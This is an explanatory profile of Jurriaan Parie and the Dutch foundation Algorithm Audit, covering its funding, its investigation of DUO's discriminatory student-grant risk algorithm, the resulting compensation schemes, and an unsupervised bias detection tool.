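# Jurriaan Parie and the Dutch NGO Algorithm Audit

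## Who is Jurriaan Parie, and what did he do before Algorithm Audit?

Jurriaan Parie is a Dutch mathematician and data scientist. He co-founded and directs Algorithm Audit, a non-profit foundation in The Hague that tests algorithms for bias and advises on their fair use. The foundation's best-known investigation concerned an algorithm that DUO, the Dutch Executive Agency for Education, used to choose students for checks on their grants.

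### Risk profiling and indirect discrimination

Agencies that pay out grants or benefits can rarely check every recipient, so some use a risk profiling algorithm to decide whom to inspect. The algorithm uses a few characteristics of each person to score the risk that something is wrong, then sorts the scores into categories such as "high risk" and "low risk". Officials may write the scoring rules by hand, or a statistical model may derive them from old cases. Inspectors check the people with the highest scores, including some who have not broken any rule but still have to explain themselves.

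An algorithm that leaves out ethnicity or sex can still treat people unequally if it uses proxy variables, which are seemingly neutral characteristics that correlate with protected ones. For example, where most part-time workers are women, a pension rule that disadvantages part-timers mostly affects women, even if it doesn't mention sex. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025), which Parie wrote with six others, describes such a case from Spain. The Court of Justice of the European Union found indirect discrimination in that case in 2012, when women made up more than 80% of Spain's part-time workers.

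In European law, indirect discrimination is a neutral-looking rule or practice that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. An organisation can justify an unequal effect if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Preventing the misuse of public money is a legitimate aim, but it is harder for an agency to show that this particular profile serves that aim and that nothing less harmful would have worked.

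Algorithms that learn from data may also pick up a proxy that nobody knew about. *Non discriminatie bij algoritmes* (2022), a message to the Dutch parliament from the Rathenau Instituut, which studies technology and society, gives the example of a previously unknown link between credit card data and gender. A model that finds such a link can treat men and women differently even though its developers never gave it anyone's gender. But discrimination does not require machine learning, and Holstege and colleagues cite DUO's algorithm, a simple set of hand-written rules with three ordinary characteristics, as proof.

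Bias testing means measuring whether an algorithm treats groups of people differently, and by how much. The most direct test compares how often each group receives the label "high risk". If f(x) = 1 stands for that label, the test is whether

P(f(x) = 1 | group A) = P(f(x) = 1 | group B).

Statisticians call this equality demographic parity. Suppose a profile labels 30 of every 100 people in one group as high risk and 10 of every 100 in another. The gap is 20 percentage points, and the tester must then work out whether chance could explain it and which characteristics produce it. Other measures compare how often the algorithm is right about each group. These need more data, because the tester must know who actually broke the rules, and an agency usually knows that only about the people it has checked.

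Even the simple comparison requires the tester to know who belongs to which group. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, so an agency that wants to test its algorithm for ethnic bias often lacks the data it needs. The EU's 2024 AI Act allows an exception where such data are strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. According to Holstege and colleagues, it remains uncertain how the two laws fit together. They also insist that a statistical result cannot establish unlawful discrimination unless people judge it against the law.

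### The childcare benefits scandal

These questions reached national politics in the Netherlands through the childcare benefits scandal, the *toeslagenaffaire*. For years, the Tax and Customs Administration wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded they repay their childcare benefits, which pushed many families into debt. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

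The tax administration used the dual nationality of Dutch citizens as an indicator in an algorithm that automatically labelled some benefit applications as high-risk, according to Compact, a magazine published by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. KPMG and the Dutch Data Protection Authority both investigated and concluded that the administration had wrongfully kept these sensitive data for years and had unlawfully used a blacklist. Dual nationality is a far cruder indicator than part-time work, because it singles out people with ties to another country almost by definition.

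Attention soon spread to other public bodies. Rotterdam gave residents risk scores to predict welfare fraud, and the city's court of audit raised concerns about inputs such as gender and residential area. When members of parliament asked about the Rotterdam report, the government acknowledged that bias can arise when variables in a dataset draw distinctions indirectly (Tweede Kamer, 2021). Later that year, in *Speech Ewout Irrgang, Vice-President Netherlands Court of Audit*, Irrgang (2021) referred to new media reports that one of the tax office's algorithms, by then out of use, had caused people on lower incomes to face fraud checks more often between 2013 and 2016.

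There was less agreement on the remedy. An opinion article in the trade magazine Computable argued that the government should not use an algorithm it cannot understand, and complained that these systems seemed to lack any form of public control. *Nooit meer een ‘schending van de rechtsstaat’* (2021), published on the rule-of-law website Nederland Rechtsstaat, was warier of a ban. It argued that algorithms can discriminate but can also help to detect discrimination, and that banning them before trying to fix the problems might be a missed opportunity. It added that strict limits on government alone could leave the public sector further behind the large technology companies.

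Nearly six years after the cabinet resigned, the control that Computable found missing was still limited, at least at the tax administration. In November 2026, the Data Protection Authority reported that the administration had so far examined only 3 of 100 algorithms, according to the headline of Drimble's *Belastingdienst hield tot dusverre slechts 3 van 100 algoritmes tegen het licht* (2026).

### Mathematics in Utrecht

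Parie came to this field from mathematics. In 2019 he was affiliated with the Mathematical Institute of Utrecht University, as listed in *Prune Sampling* (Phillipson, Parie and Weikamp, 2019), which presented a new method for calculating probabilities. *Jurriaan Parie*, a short profile by the European Institute of Public Administration (EIPA), which lists him as an external expert, mentions only "a background in mathematics". *Fair algorithms*, an article by SIDN, the organisation behind the .nl internet domain, describes him as a mathematician and data scientist. Neither source names a degree, a university or a graduation year, and the 2019 paper does not show whether he was a student or a member of staff at Utrecht.

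Frank Phillipson worked at TNO, a Dutch institute for applied research, and Ron Weikamp at the University of Amsterdam. The Dutch Ministry of Defence supported the project, which dealt with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect uncertain quantities, and each quantity has a table of its probabilities given the quantities that point to it. Researchers use these networks for genetic linkage and defence systems, among other things. Calculating the probabilities exactly often takes too much computation, so researchers estimate them with a program that moves at random between possible states of the network and records how much time it spends in each. Gibbs sampling, one of the most common ways to do this, redraws one quantity at a time while holding the others fixed. It can fail when one quantity fully determines another. Suppose A is 0 or 1 with equal probability,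 and B always copies A. If the program starts with both at 0, it can't change A while B is 0, and it can't change B while A is 0. It therefore stays there and estimates that A is always 0, when the true probability of 0 is one half.

Prune Sampling escapes by changing both quantities in one step. It keeps the table entries that make up the current state and deletes each other entry with a probability of one minus the entry's value, so entries of 0 are always deleted and entries of 1 never are. The program then lists every state that is still possible and picks one with equal probability. When it starts from (0,0), the entry for A = 1 is one half, so it survives half the time. If the entry is deleted, only (0,0) remains. If it survives, the program picks (0,0) or (1,1) with equal probability. The chance of staying at (0,0) is therefore ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾, and the chance of moving to (1,1) is ¼.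 The same probabilities apply in the other direction, so in the long run the program spends half its time in each state, which is correct. Phillipson and his co-authors prove that the method converges to the right distribution on every discrete network of this kind.

The guarantee comes with drawbacks. The three mathematicians compared their method with two standard techniques, Gibbs sampling and Metropolis sampling, on nine benchmark networks, using 100 runs of 25,000 samples. Where the standard methods converged to the right answer, Prune Sampling was less accurate and needed more samples to settle. However, it often took less time. On a network of eight quantities it took 0.53 seconds to reach a set level of stability, compared with 2.72 for Gibbs and 1.31 for Metropolis. On a grid of 64 quantities it took 105 seconds, compared with about 20 and 9, because the list of remaining states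 had grown so long. These timings measure how soon the estimates become steady, but steady estimates can still be wrong. Phillipson and colleagues had also expected their method to do well on the grids, where half of the relations were deterministic, but it did not. They concluded that it could compete on small and medium-sized networks, while standard methods still performed better on large ones.

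### Consulting and a newspaper article

Before he became director of Algorithm Audit, Parie worked as an "AI validator in industry", according to *Interview with Jurriaan Parie, Samaa Mohammad and Ariën Voogt from Algorithm Audit*, published by European AI Fund, one of the foundation's funders. EIPA describes a career in corporate consulting, which may refer to the same job or a different one. Neither organisation names an employer or gives dates, so it is unclear how long he worked in business.

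A validator looks for mistakes in a model that other people have built. If a lender has a model that predicts which customers will fail to repay, the validator might check the data, repeat the calculations and compare the predictions with what customers later did. In *Zonder gedegen validatie van algoritme geen publiek vertrouwen meer*, Özer (2022), a partner at KPMG, wrote that the firm's validators apply a fixed framework with four aspects, run technical tests, and report observations, findings and recommendations to the organisation. Özer presented independent validation as a safeguard against unjustified bias and a way to keep an algorithm within legal and ethical limits. Practice differs between firms, and Parie's own assignments are not public.

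On 20 July 2021, six months after the cabinet resigned, the national newspaper *de Volkskrant* published an opinion piece by Parie (2021), *Opinie*. Its headline translates roughly as "Pay attention, if we want algorithms without discrimination in government".

According to EIPA, Parie left consulting to contribute to a fairer digital future "without focussing on profit maximization". EIPA's text is a promotional profile and does not describe the circumstances of his departure. In an interview with the European AI Fund, Parie and his fellow board members Samaa Mohammad and Ariën Voogt gave a more specific reason for working on a non-profit basis. They believe that the norms for testing AI for bias should come from joint work with the groups in society that have a stake in them, and that private auditors should not dictate them.

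## How did Algorithm Audit begin, who runs it and who pays for it?

Parie set up Algorithm Audit with the philosopher Ariën Voogt as a *stichting*, the Dutch legal form for a foundation. A stichting has no members or shareholders. A board runs it for the purpose stated in its statutes, and Dutch law forbids it from paying its surplus to its founders or board members. It may still employ people and charge clients for work such as audits.

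The founding date is less clear, since SIDN names the two founders but gives no year. In 2022 Parie gave a webinar on "AI and ad hoc bias" with Ola Al Khatib, a legal scholar who has been part of the foundation's core team. Al Khatib's Utrecht University staff profile, *Mr. O.A. (Ola) Al Khatib LLM*, lists the webinar but does not connect it with Algorithm Audit. The foundation existed by 12 September 2023, when Voogt appeared as board member and co-founder of "stichting Algorithm Audit" in a talk at the Dutch Internet Governance Forum, *Bottom-up algoritmes toetsen* (Voogt, 2023).

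Voogt gave the talk while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. The planned law required developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, use unbiased data and undergo a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the requirements. Voogt asked what demands such as "fairness" and "explainability" mean in practice, and called them open norms. An open norm is a legal standard that doesn't specify how it applies to a particular case. For example, a law may require an agency to avoid unfair bias without specifying whether it may use postcodes to select people for checks. This problem recurs throughout the foundation's work.

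Parie, Voogt and Samaa Mohammad told the European AI Fund that they review algorithms to connect such legal and ethical demands to the numbers that AI works with. The "bottom-up" in the title of Voogt's talk refers to their method of putting such questions to panels of experts and affected people, one algorithm at a time.

### Board, advisers and researchers

In the same interview, the European AI Fund introduced Parie as director and board member, and Voogt and Mohammad as board members. Mohammad was a digital ethics specialist in industry, and Voogt was pursuing a PhD in philosophy and theology at the Protestant Theological University in Amsterdam. The interview is undated, but the board members speak of the "upcoming European AI Act", so it took place before the EU adopted the law in 2024. A podcast notice from PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Algorithm audits in the Digital Services Act*, also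 lists Parie as director. According to the notice, the European Commission had adopted its rules for auditing large online platforms "last month", so the notice dates from November 2023.

Later descriptions are vaguer about Parie's post. A February 2025 paper by Holstege and colleagues lists him as corresponding author, affiliated with Algorithm Audit, but gives no job title. An undated EIPA profile calls him a co-founder. Neither description suggests that he has stepped down, but they don't establish who directs the foundation at the end of 2026.

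Utrecht University says Al Khatib moved from the core team to the advisory board but gives no date. Al Khatib is a PhD candidate at the university's Molengraaff Institute for Private Law and has lectured on how algorithms affect legal protection in Dutch social security.

The research team is partly academic. Besides Parie, three of the seven people who wrote the 2025 paper on DUO's algorithm gave Algorithm Audit as their affiliation: Krsto Proroković, Joel Persson and Lukas Snoek. Floris Holstege, the first author, gave the University of Amsterdam. But on the *Policy work* page of a personal website, Holstege reports having led the quantitative research on DUO for Algorithm Audit while doing a PhD. The foundation can therefore draw on expertise beyond its own payroll, but it also depends on people with other jobs. The board members told the European AI Fund that they sometimes struggled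 to keep up with everything, and that publicity was lagging behind the core work.

### Grants and a prize

Two funders have given the foundation grants. One is the European AI & Society Fund (or European AI Fund), which distributes money from philanthropic foundations. The fund's *Annual report 2023* (2024) presents Algorithm Audit's in-depth analysis as an example of the local work its grantees do alongside their work on EU legislation. In the interview, the board members valued the money and also the credibility that the connection gave them among auditors abroad.

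The other is the SIDN Fund, whose grant came without restrictive conditions. Many grants pay only for an agreed project, which can leave an organisation with no money for rent or accounts. Parie told SIDN that its grant had helped to pay for an office in The Hague and for professional financial advice, because the bookkeeping had become too complex for the team. Algorithm Audit also brought in experienced software developers to refine its technical tools, and recruited people from business. Parie described it as still "finding our feet and expanding". SIDN's article is undated but probably comes from 2024. Neither it nor the European AI Fund's interview gives a sum.

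On 19 January 2026, the Koninklijke Hollandsche Maatschappij der Wetenschappen (KHMW), a learned society in Haarlem, gave Algorithm Audit the first of its two Brouwer Vertrouwensprijzen, which reward projects that strengthen trust in Dutch society. It chose from 54 entries. In its speech, the jury of KHMW (2026) praised the foundation for giving citizens a grip on technology that affects their lives and for helping to expose abuses. The jury did not mention the prize money, but the previous year's first prize was €100,000, according to KHMW's *Prijzenoverzicht 2025*, so the foundation may have received a similar amount. In its call for the next round, *Circulaire Brouwer Vertrouwensprijs 2027*, KHMW says the prize should help winners expand faster and on a larger scale.

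The remaining income comes from projects. SIDN describes several of them but doesn't state the fees, so it is unclear whether the foundation depends mainly on clients or grants.

### Work for public bodies and companies

The foundation's best-known commission, which began in 2023, is its investigation of DUO's student-grant algorithm. It has also worked for the City of Amsterdam, creating resources to help the city document its algorithms and be more open about them. SIDN describes that project as recent, which again suggests a date of 2024 or shortly before.

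Parie saw a wider need among local authorities. New European rules on AI come on top of existing Dutch rules, and Parie called it "a daunting task" for a medium-sized municipality to work out what it must add. Algorithm Audit designs procedures that set out the legal requirements and how to meet them. Officials use these to check their own algorithms, so the work is closer to advice than to auditing.

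One private client rents out shared cars in big cities. Its algorithms detect reckless driving from data on how customers drive, such as fast cornering and sudden heavy braking. Algorithm Audit was examining whether the company recognises these patterns fairly and whether its interventions to limit damage are reasonable. A driver might brake hard because a child has run into the road, which the braking data alone would not show. SIDN does not name the company, and the review was still under way when the article appeared.

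Some reviews start without a client's request. The European AI Fund interview includes an invitation to submit cases, and the board members said that they also approach AI experts in various professions to find ethical issues worth reviewing. Their examples included a program that classifies Twitter messages as disinformation and another that blurs parts of images. In late 2023 the foundation published advice on how municipalities should select welfare recipients for re-examination. According to Leiden University (2023), the controversial risk model that Rotterdam had used until 2021 prompted this advice.

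### Equality bodies and the Council of Europe

Parie told SIDN that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, had chosen Algorithm Audit to spend two years helping equality bodies oversee public institutions' use of AI. Equality bodies are public institutions, such as the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, that help victims of discrimination and monitor whether governments and others treat people equally. The work, the foundation's largest known project abroad, would begin "over the autumn and winter".

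Equality bodies need technical help partly because they often don't know which systems a government uses. Xenidis (2025), in *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination in Europe*, describes how French civil society groups used a freedom of information request to learn how the family benefits agency scores the risk of fraud and error. They obtained the code of former models but not of the current one, and the agency blacked out parts of the lists of variables. Under the AI Act, designated public bodies that protect fundamental rights may demand the documentation of high-risk systems, but they still need staff who can understand it.

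Parie's description closely matches a project that the Council of Europe started in September 2024. The Council of Europe's *Launch of the first EU/CoE joint multi-country project on AI and Discrimination* announced two years of support, co-funded by the EU, for the equality bodies of Belgium, Finland and Portugal. *Upholding equality and non-discrimination by Equality bodies*, also from the Council of Europe, describes plans to train the equality bodies' staff, write policy guidelines and develop a protocol for assessing cases of discrimination by AI.

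The protocol became a step-by-step method for caseworkers, who first work out whether a complaint may involve AI, then investigate whether the system may discriminate, and finally decide on a remedy. Experts tried out a draft in Brussels on 15 April 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *New tool to tackle algorithmic discrimination* (2026). The Council has since published the method in several languages. It also scheduled an event on AI and equality in Brussels for 17 September 2026.

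It is unclear which part of this work Algorithm Audit did. Xenidis wrote the legal report and thanks three national consultants, none of them from the foundation. Kris Shrishak and Soizic Pénicaud wrote the guidelines, *European policy guidelines on AI and algorithm-driven discrimination*. The Council's announcements don't name the assessment method's author or the trainers, so the foundation may have contributed to the method or the training. Or Parie may have been describing a different contract.

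### Independence from clients

A client can influence an audit by choosing which algorithm the auditor sees, narrowing the question, holding back data or keeping the report to itself. An auditor who hopes for another commission may also soften the wording. Calling the work an audit guarantees little. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* points out that the term has no settled meaning for algorithms and can cover anything from a self-assessment to a rigorous review by outsiders with access to the data.

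Some organisations protect themselves by refusing money from certain sources. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom accepts nothing from governments, according to its *Annual report 2024*, and relies on thousands of donors, as well as companies, foundations and project subsidies. But it can campaign and go to court without a government's cooperation, whereas Algorithm Audit could not have tested DUO's algorithm in the same way without student records that only DUO could supply. An auditor can accept an agency's data without its money, but then someone else has to pay. Xenidis argues that proper audits are part of the cost of using these systems lawfully, which is a reason for governments to fund them.

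The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to pay for their own yearly audits. To help protect the auditor's judgement, the fee may not depend on the result, and the auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous twelve months. These rules do not cover Algorithm Audit's work for Dutch public bodies, but the second would be a useful test because the foundation both reviews algorithms and helps authorities design their controls. If it did both for the same system, it would be judging its own work, but none of its known projects shows such an overlap.

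The foundation bases its case for independence partly on being a non-profit. It has no shareholders who gain from pleasing clients, and unrestricted grants make it easier to turn down a bad commission. It still has to pay salaries and rent, though, and a non-profit can have interests besides money. The board members told the European AI Fund that technical standards should require panels of stakeholders when someone assesses AI for bias. Algorithm Audit specialises in convening such panels, so it stands to benefit from such a rule, though it may also sincerely believe in it.

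The board members also said that they cannot certify algorithms, because there are no established criteria for calling one "ok". A client therefore can't buy certification, though it can still quote a favourable review in its own defence.

Publication gives stronger protection, because it lets critics examine the foundation's reasoning. Holstege and colleagues note that organisations do not always have to disclose audit reports, but Algorithm Audit published its findings on DUO and released its bias detection tool as open-source software. Outsiders can inspect the method but can't fully repeat the analysis, because DUO's data are not public. The investigation also shows that the foundation can deliver bad news to an agency it works with, since the education minister apologised after its first report. However, according to Holstege, DUO's algorithm was already under suspicion by then, so the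 agency had reason to want a credible outsider. A harder test would be a damaging finding about a client that nobody yet suspected, under a contract that guaranteed publication whatever the result.

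## What did the investigation of the student-grant algorithm find, and what was Parie's part in it?

DUO pays a grant, the *uitwonendenbeurs*, to students who live away from their parents. Some students claimed it for an address where they did not live, so DUO carried out checks. The Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), a letter from the education minister to parliament, sets out the four steps that DUO followed from 2012 to June 2023. An algorithm gave every recipient a risk score. DUO staff went through the list and decided whose home to visit. An outside firm made the visit or questioned the neighbours, and DUO used the firm's report to decide whether the student was entitled to the grant. Students who were not entitled had to repay the money and could also be fined.

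### Three rules and a score

The score depended on a student's type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Holstege and colleagues give the formula:

risk score = education factor × (points for age and distance + age correction)

The education factor was 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational education (mbo 1–2), 1.1 for the higher levels (mbo 3–4), 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. Points for age and distance ranged from 5 (for someone over 25 who lived more than 50 kilometres from their parents) to 120 (for someone under 19 with the same postcode as their parents). The correction added as many as 30 points for some older students whose ages in different records did not match. DUO treated a score of 60 or more as high risk.

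Four students aged 21 who each live seven kilometres from their parents would all get 55 points for age and distance, with no age correction. The education factor would change this to 66 for the mbo 1–2 student, 61 for the mbo 3–4 student, 55 for the student in higher professional education and 44 for the university student. Only the two vocational students would count as high risk, although the four differ only in their type of education.

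### The first report

In June 2023 Dutch journalists reported that lawyers had represented 376 students in disputes with DUO over the grant, 367 of whom had a migration background. Lawyers' clients are not a representative sample of the students DUO checked, but the figure led education minister Robbert Dijkgraaf to stop the risk-based selection at once. DUO switched to random checks and commissioned Algorithm Audit to investigate, while the ministry hired the accounting firm PwC.

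Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* ("Preventing bias", 2024) reached parliament on 1 March 2024. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, had not yet supplied the data needed to measure bias by migration background, so the researchers instead examined whether the three criteria predicted misuse and whether DUO's staff had followed the scores.

For the first question they used two random samples that DUO had checked without the algorithm, of 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017. Only 14 students in the first sample and 11 in the second had received the grant unduly. In 2014 the rate was higher among mbo 3–4 students (4 of 53) than among university students (4 of 169), but the 2017 sample, which covered only vocational students, showed no significant difference between the two vocational levels. The evidence for age was weaker. The algorithm gave young students the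 most points, but none of the 24 youngest students in the 2014 sample had broken the rules. Distance had some support in 2014, when 5 of the 21 students who lived between a metre and a kilometre from their parents had misused the grant, compared with none of the 137 who lived more than 50 kilometres away. In 2017, however, there was no misuse among the 24 students in the nearer group. Algorithm Audit concluded that the samples gave too little support for using education or age, and supported only some of the distance categories. With so few violations, the samples can't prove that education and age don't predict misuse, but DUO had no good evidence that they do.

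DUO has a serious argument in its favour, because in 2014 its selection process found misuse in 38.9% of cases, compared with 3.6% in the random sample, and Algorithm Audit called the process effective. But the algorithm and the staff produced that success rate together, so it does not justify each criterion. An effective process can also put most of its burden on one group.

The researchers then compared the risk scores with the staff's choices of whom to visit. In 2014, students with the same postcode as their parents had risk scores 3.7 times the average, but their chance of a home visit was 8.3 times the average. Algorithm Audit thought the likely cause was DUO's work instructions, which told staff to look for students who lived near their parents or with relatives. Staff therefore considered distance when they read the list, although the score already included it.

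DUO checked in 2019 whether the algorithm discriminated directly, but the researchers found no sign that DUO had ever checked for indirect discrimination. Although the criteria had been public since 2012, the researchers found no outside party that had warned DUO about them. Others did raise concerns about the checks more generally, and the Ministerie van OCW acknowledged that it and DUO had not responded adequately to earlier signs of possible unwanted effects.

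### The follow-up with data on migration background

Statistics Netherlands supplied its data on 6 May 2024, and Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) followed later that month. The minister's letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, confirms that neither PwC nor Algorithm Audit had the data earlier, so the first measurement by migration background dates from May 2024. Holstege and colleagues write that the original audit, which they date to 2023, relied on these data, but the two reports and the minister's letter contradict this.

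The data covered groups of students, with no records of individuals. A student had a non-European migration background if they, or at least one parent, were born outside Europe. In 2014 this applied to 22% of the 248,650 grant recipients. Algorithm Audit compared them with students of Dutch origin and found that:

- the algorithm labelled them high risk 2.0 times as often, or roughly 28% of them against 14%;
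- DUO selected them for a check 6.2 times as often, or roughly 3.2% against 0.5%;
- they were 3.0 times as likely to have a home visit that found no misuse.

The figure of 6.2 already includes the effect of the algorithm. Comparing students with the same risk label isolates the effect of the staff, who made the disparity much larger. Among students labelled high risk, staff chose those with a non-European background 5.5 times as often as those of Dutch origin. Among students labelled low risk, the ratio was 1.8.

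At this stage investigators looked at students' social media and at who else lived at the address, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). Algorithm Audit found no evidence of prejudice among individual officials. It suggested that the instructions could have caused the disparity, for instance because they excluded student houses from home visits. But it did not investigate how the disparity arose during manual selection, which was the largest part of the problem.

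The algorithm's own contribution is easier to trace. In 2014, 63.3% of grant recipients in mbo 1–2 had a non-European background, compared with 13.2% at university. The share was above 40% among students who lived within a kilometre of their parents and 11.1% among those more than 50 kilometres away. The extra points for vocational education and short distances therefore went disproportionately to students with a non-European background, which made both criteria proxy variables for background. Age partly offset this effect, because the algorithm gave older students fewer points and recipients over 25 often had a non-European background.

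The ratio of 2.0 is for 2014. In 2019, when most recipients were vocational students, it was 0.9. Many students born outside Europe had parents whose address DUO did not know, and the algorithm put these students in a separate "unknown risk" category. Students born in the Netherlands to non-European parents were still overrepresented in the high-risk categories, and DUO still selected students with a non-European background 3.6 times as often as students of Dutch origin.

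Of the students whom DUO found to have misused the grant in 2014, 86.3% had a non-European background. This does not establish that students with a non-European background broke the rules more often, because an agency that checks one group more will also catch more of its members. Algorithm Audit called this a magnifying-glass effect. The random samples were too small to show whether the actual rates of misuse differed.

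### Apology and compensation

Dijkgraaf and the director-general of DUO apologised for indirect discrimination on 1 March 2024, the day the first report reached parliament. Holstege attributes the minister's apology to that report, but the Ministerie van OCW says the minister based the finding of indirect discrimination on PwC's research. PwC used migration figures by postcode and thought it plausible that DUO checked applicants from neighbourhoods with many migrants more often than their scores would suggest. Algorithm Audit had explicitly left the legal question open.

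Its first report helped answer whether the unequal treatment could be justified. In its letter, the ministry cited the random samples as evidence that age and education predicted misuse too poorly to be suitable or necessary criteria. After the follow-up, the minister told the Tweede Kamer that the situation was worse than the ministry had suspected. Computable reported that the Data Protection Authority also found the algorithm discriminatory and unlawful.

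In November 2024 the next minister, Eppo Bruins, decided to cancel every fine and repayment demand that resulted from the risk-based checks between 2012 and June 2023. A court had just excluded the evidence from one student's case because DUO had obtained it through a discriminatory selection, and Bruins expected other judges to do the same. The €61 million plan covered about 10,000 students, with €47 million for repayments and €14 million for administration. The algorithm had scored more than 350,000 students, but most never faced a check or a penalty.

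Repayment has been slow. In February 2025 Bruins planned to transfer about €200,000 to a first group, according to Erasmus Magazine's *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO* (2025). Several dozen students had already asked DUO to reverse its decisions, and the minister told the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, that these requests could not wait until the budget was approved. The Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), dated 2 April, says the first revisions and repayments began in September 2025, presumably meaning those in the general operation. DUO expects to finish them in 2028. The letter does not state how much DUO has paid.

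The same letter accepts that the state is liable for further damage and announces a second scheme:

- About 10,000 students who received a penalty can accept €2,000 plus interest, or ask DUO to assess their individual losses.
- About 12,000 students who had a home visit but no penalty will receive an offer of €500.
- Up to 4,000 students from pilots between 2009 and 2012 must come forward themselves.

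This scheme should cost about €80 million, half of it for administration, and run until 2030. It brings the expected total to roughly €141 million.

Both schemes also pay students who did misuse the grant. The government considers this undesirable but sees no lawful alternative, since it cannot use the evidence against them or collect new evidence years later. In *Motie van het lid Boomsma*, a parliamentary motion on the €2,000 payments, Boomsma (2026) described compensation as appropriate for people the government had wrongly labelled as fraudsters.

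There is also disagreement about whether DUO should use such a profile again. Algorithm Audit recommended a fuller justification before any return to profiling, and preferred two risk categories to the original six. Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026) reports that a state commission against discrimination and racism went further in June 2026, citing DUO's case and advising the government to stop all data-driven profiling in public services.

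### Looking for bias without ethnic data

Few organisations can ask a statistics office to link their files to data on migration background. Holstege, Parie and their five co-authors therefore used the DUO case to test a tool for unsupervised bias detection, which searches for unequally treated groups without data on ethnicity. They separately analysed data on 248,649 students from 2014 and 50,233 from 2019, 298,882 in total.

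They measured bias by demographic parity, which means equal "high risk" rates across groups. They could not compare error rates for the whole population, because DUO had established for only 3,179 students whether the grant was justified. If each student counts as 1 when the label is "high risk" and 0 otherwise, a group's average is the share of its students with that label.

The tool adapts a clustering method that Joanna Misztal-Radecka and Bipin Indurkhya published in 2021 for recommendation systems. It works as follows:

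1. Put all students in one cluster.
2. Select the cluster in which the label varies most, leaving out any that the tool has already tried to split.
3. Divide it in two by education, age and distance. Each half has a typical profile, made up of its most common characteristics, and each student joins the half whose profile matches more of their own.
4. Keep the split if both halves are large enough, then return to step 2.

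For a yes-or-no label, the variation in step 2 is the standard deviation √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of the cluster that is high risk. It is 0.17 when 3% are high risk and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half are. The tool therefore repeatedly selects clusters with mixed labels to separate the students who have the label from those who don't.

The researchers left out 34,050 students from 2014 whose risk was unknown. Among the remaining 214,599, the tool found three clusters:

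| Cluster | Students | High risk | Estimated non-European background | Typical members |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | 3% | 10% | University students living far from their parents |
| 2 | 123,203 | 19% | 17% | Often students in higher professional education |
| 3 | 35,042 | 50% | 41% | Often vocational students living near their parents |

Students in cluster 3 were labelled high risk two and a half times as often as the average for all students in the analysis, which was about 20%.

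A search for differences will usually find some, even in random data. To guard against this, the researchers formed the clusters with 80% of the students and tested them on the other 20%. In the test data, 49.5% of the students in cluster 3 were high risk, compared with 14.0% of the other students. This gap of 35.5 percentage points is far too large to attribute to chance.

They also corrected for running several tests. Three independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, have about a 14% risk of producing at least one. The Bonferroni correction reduces this by dividing the permitted risk by the number of tests, so each of the three would be allowed about 1.7%. In simulated data without bias, the correction and the separate test data together prevented false alarms. However, these two measures do not filter out trivial differences. Cluster 2 differed from the other students by only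 2 percentage points, but with 42,920 students in the test data, the difference was still statistically significant.

The researchers brought in the data on migration background only after the clustering. They knew the share of students with a non-European background for each combination of education, age and distance, and used these shares to calculate a weighted average for each cluster. For example, a cluster with 1,000 students from a combination with a 60% share and 3,000 from one with a 20% share would get an estimate of 30%. Cluster 3 had the highest estimated share and the highest rate of "high risk" labels, which matched the known disparity. The 2019 data gave two clusters with the same pattern. In one, 46% of students were labelled high risk and an estimated 36% had a non-European background; in the other, the figures were 17% and 14%.

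The match is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The tool sorted students by the same three characteristics DUO had used to calculate their scores, so it was likely to find clusters with different scores. An algorithm with dozens of inputs would be harder to analyse. The researchers also knew which disparity to look for. An auditor without the migration data would have seen a cluster of mainly vocational students living close to home, and would still have had to find out why that mattered.

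The clusters also depend on the settings. In an earlier run, which Algorithm Audit included in its follow-up report, the cluster with the most high-risk labels contained only mbo 3–4 students and so left out the mbo 1–2 students, who were the most likely to have a non-European background. Holstege and colleagues present a cluster as a starting point for experts, not as proof of discrimination. People who cannot program can use the tool through a web application.

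### Who did the work

The paper first appeared in 2025, and a version with the same seven authors followed in the IASEAI conference proceedings on 15 July 2026. Parie is listed fourth and is the corresponding author, who handles questions about the paper. That role does not indicate how much of the analysis Parie did, and Holstege reports having led the quantitative research. A grant from the SIDN Fund paid for six-month contracts for Holstege, Mackenzie Jorgensen, Kirtan Padh and Krsto Proroković during the initial research.

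As co-founder and director, Parie led the organisation that carried out the investigation, but no public document identifies which parts of the two 2024 reports were Parie's own work. The first report describes its research team as diverse and multidisciplinary but names nobody, and the follow-up doesn't list its authors either.

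## What does Parie argue in public, and where does he argue it?

Parie argues that neither the law nor statistics alone can settle whether an algorithm is fair, so people have to decide case by case, in the open and together with those affected. Most of his public statements are joint work. The fullest account, *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes* (Meuwese, Parie and Voogt, 2024), appeared in the law journal *Nederlands Juristenblad* two weeks after the first DUO report reached parliament. Anne Meuwese, a law professor at Leiden University, was on Algorithm Audit's advisory board. Parie, Voogt and Mohammad also jointly answered questions in the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Algorithm Audit*, which does not attribute answers to individuals.

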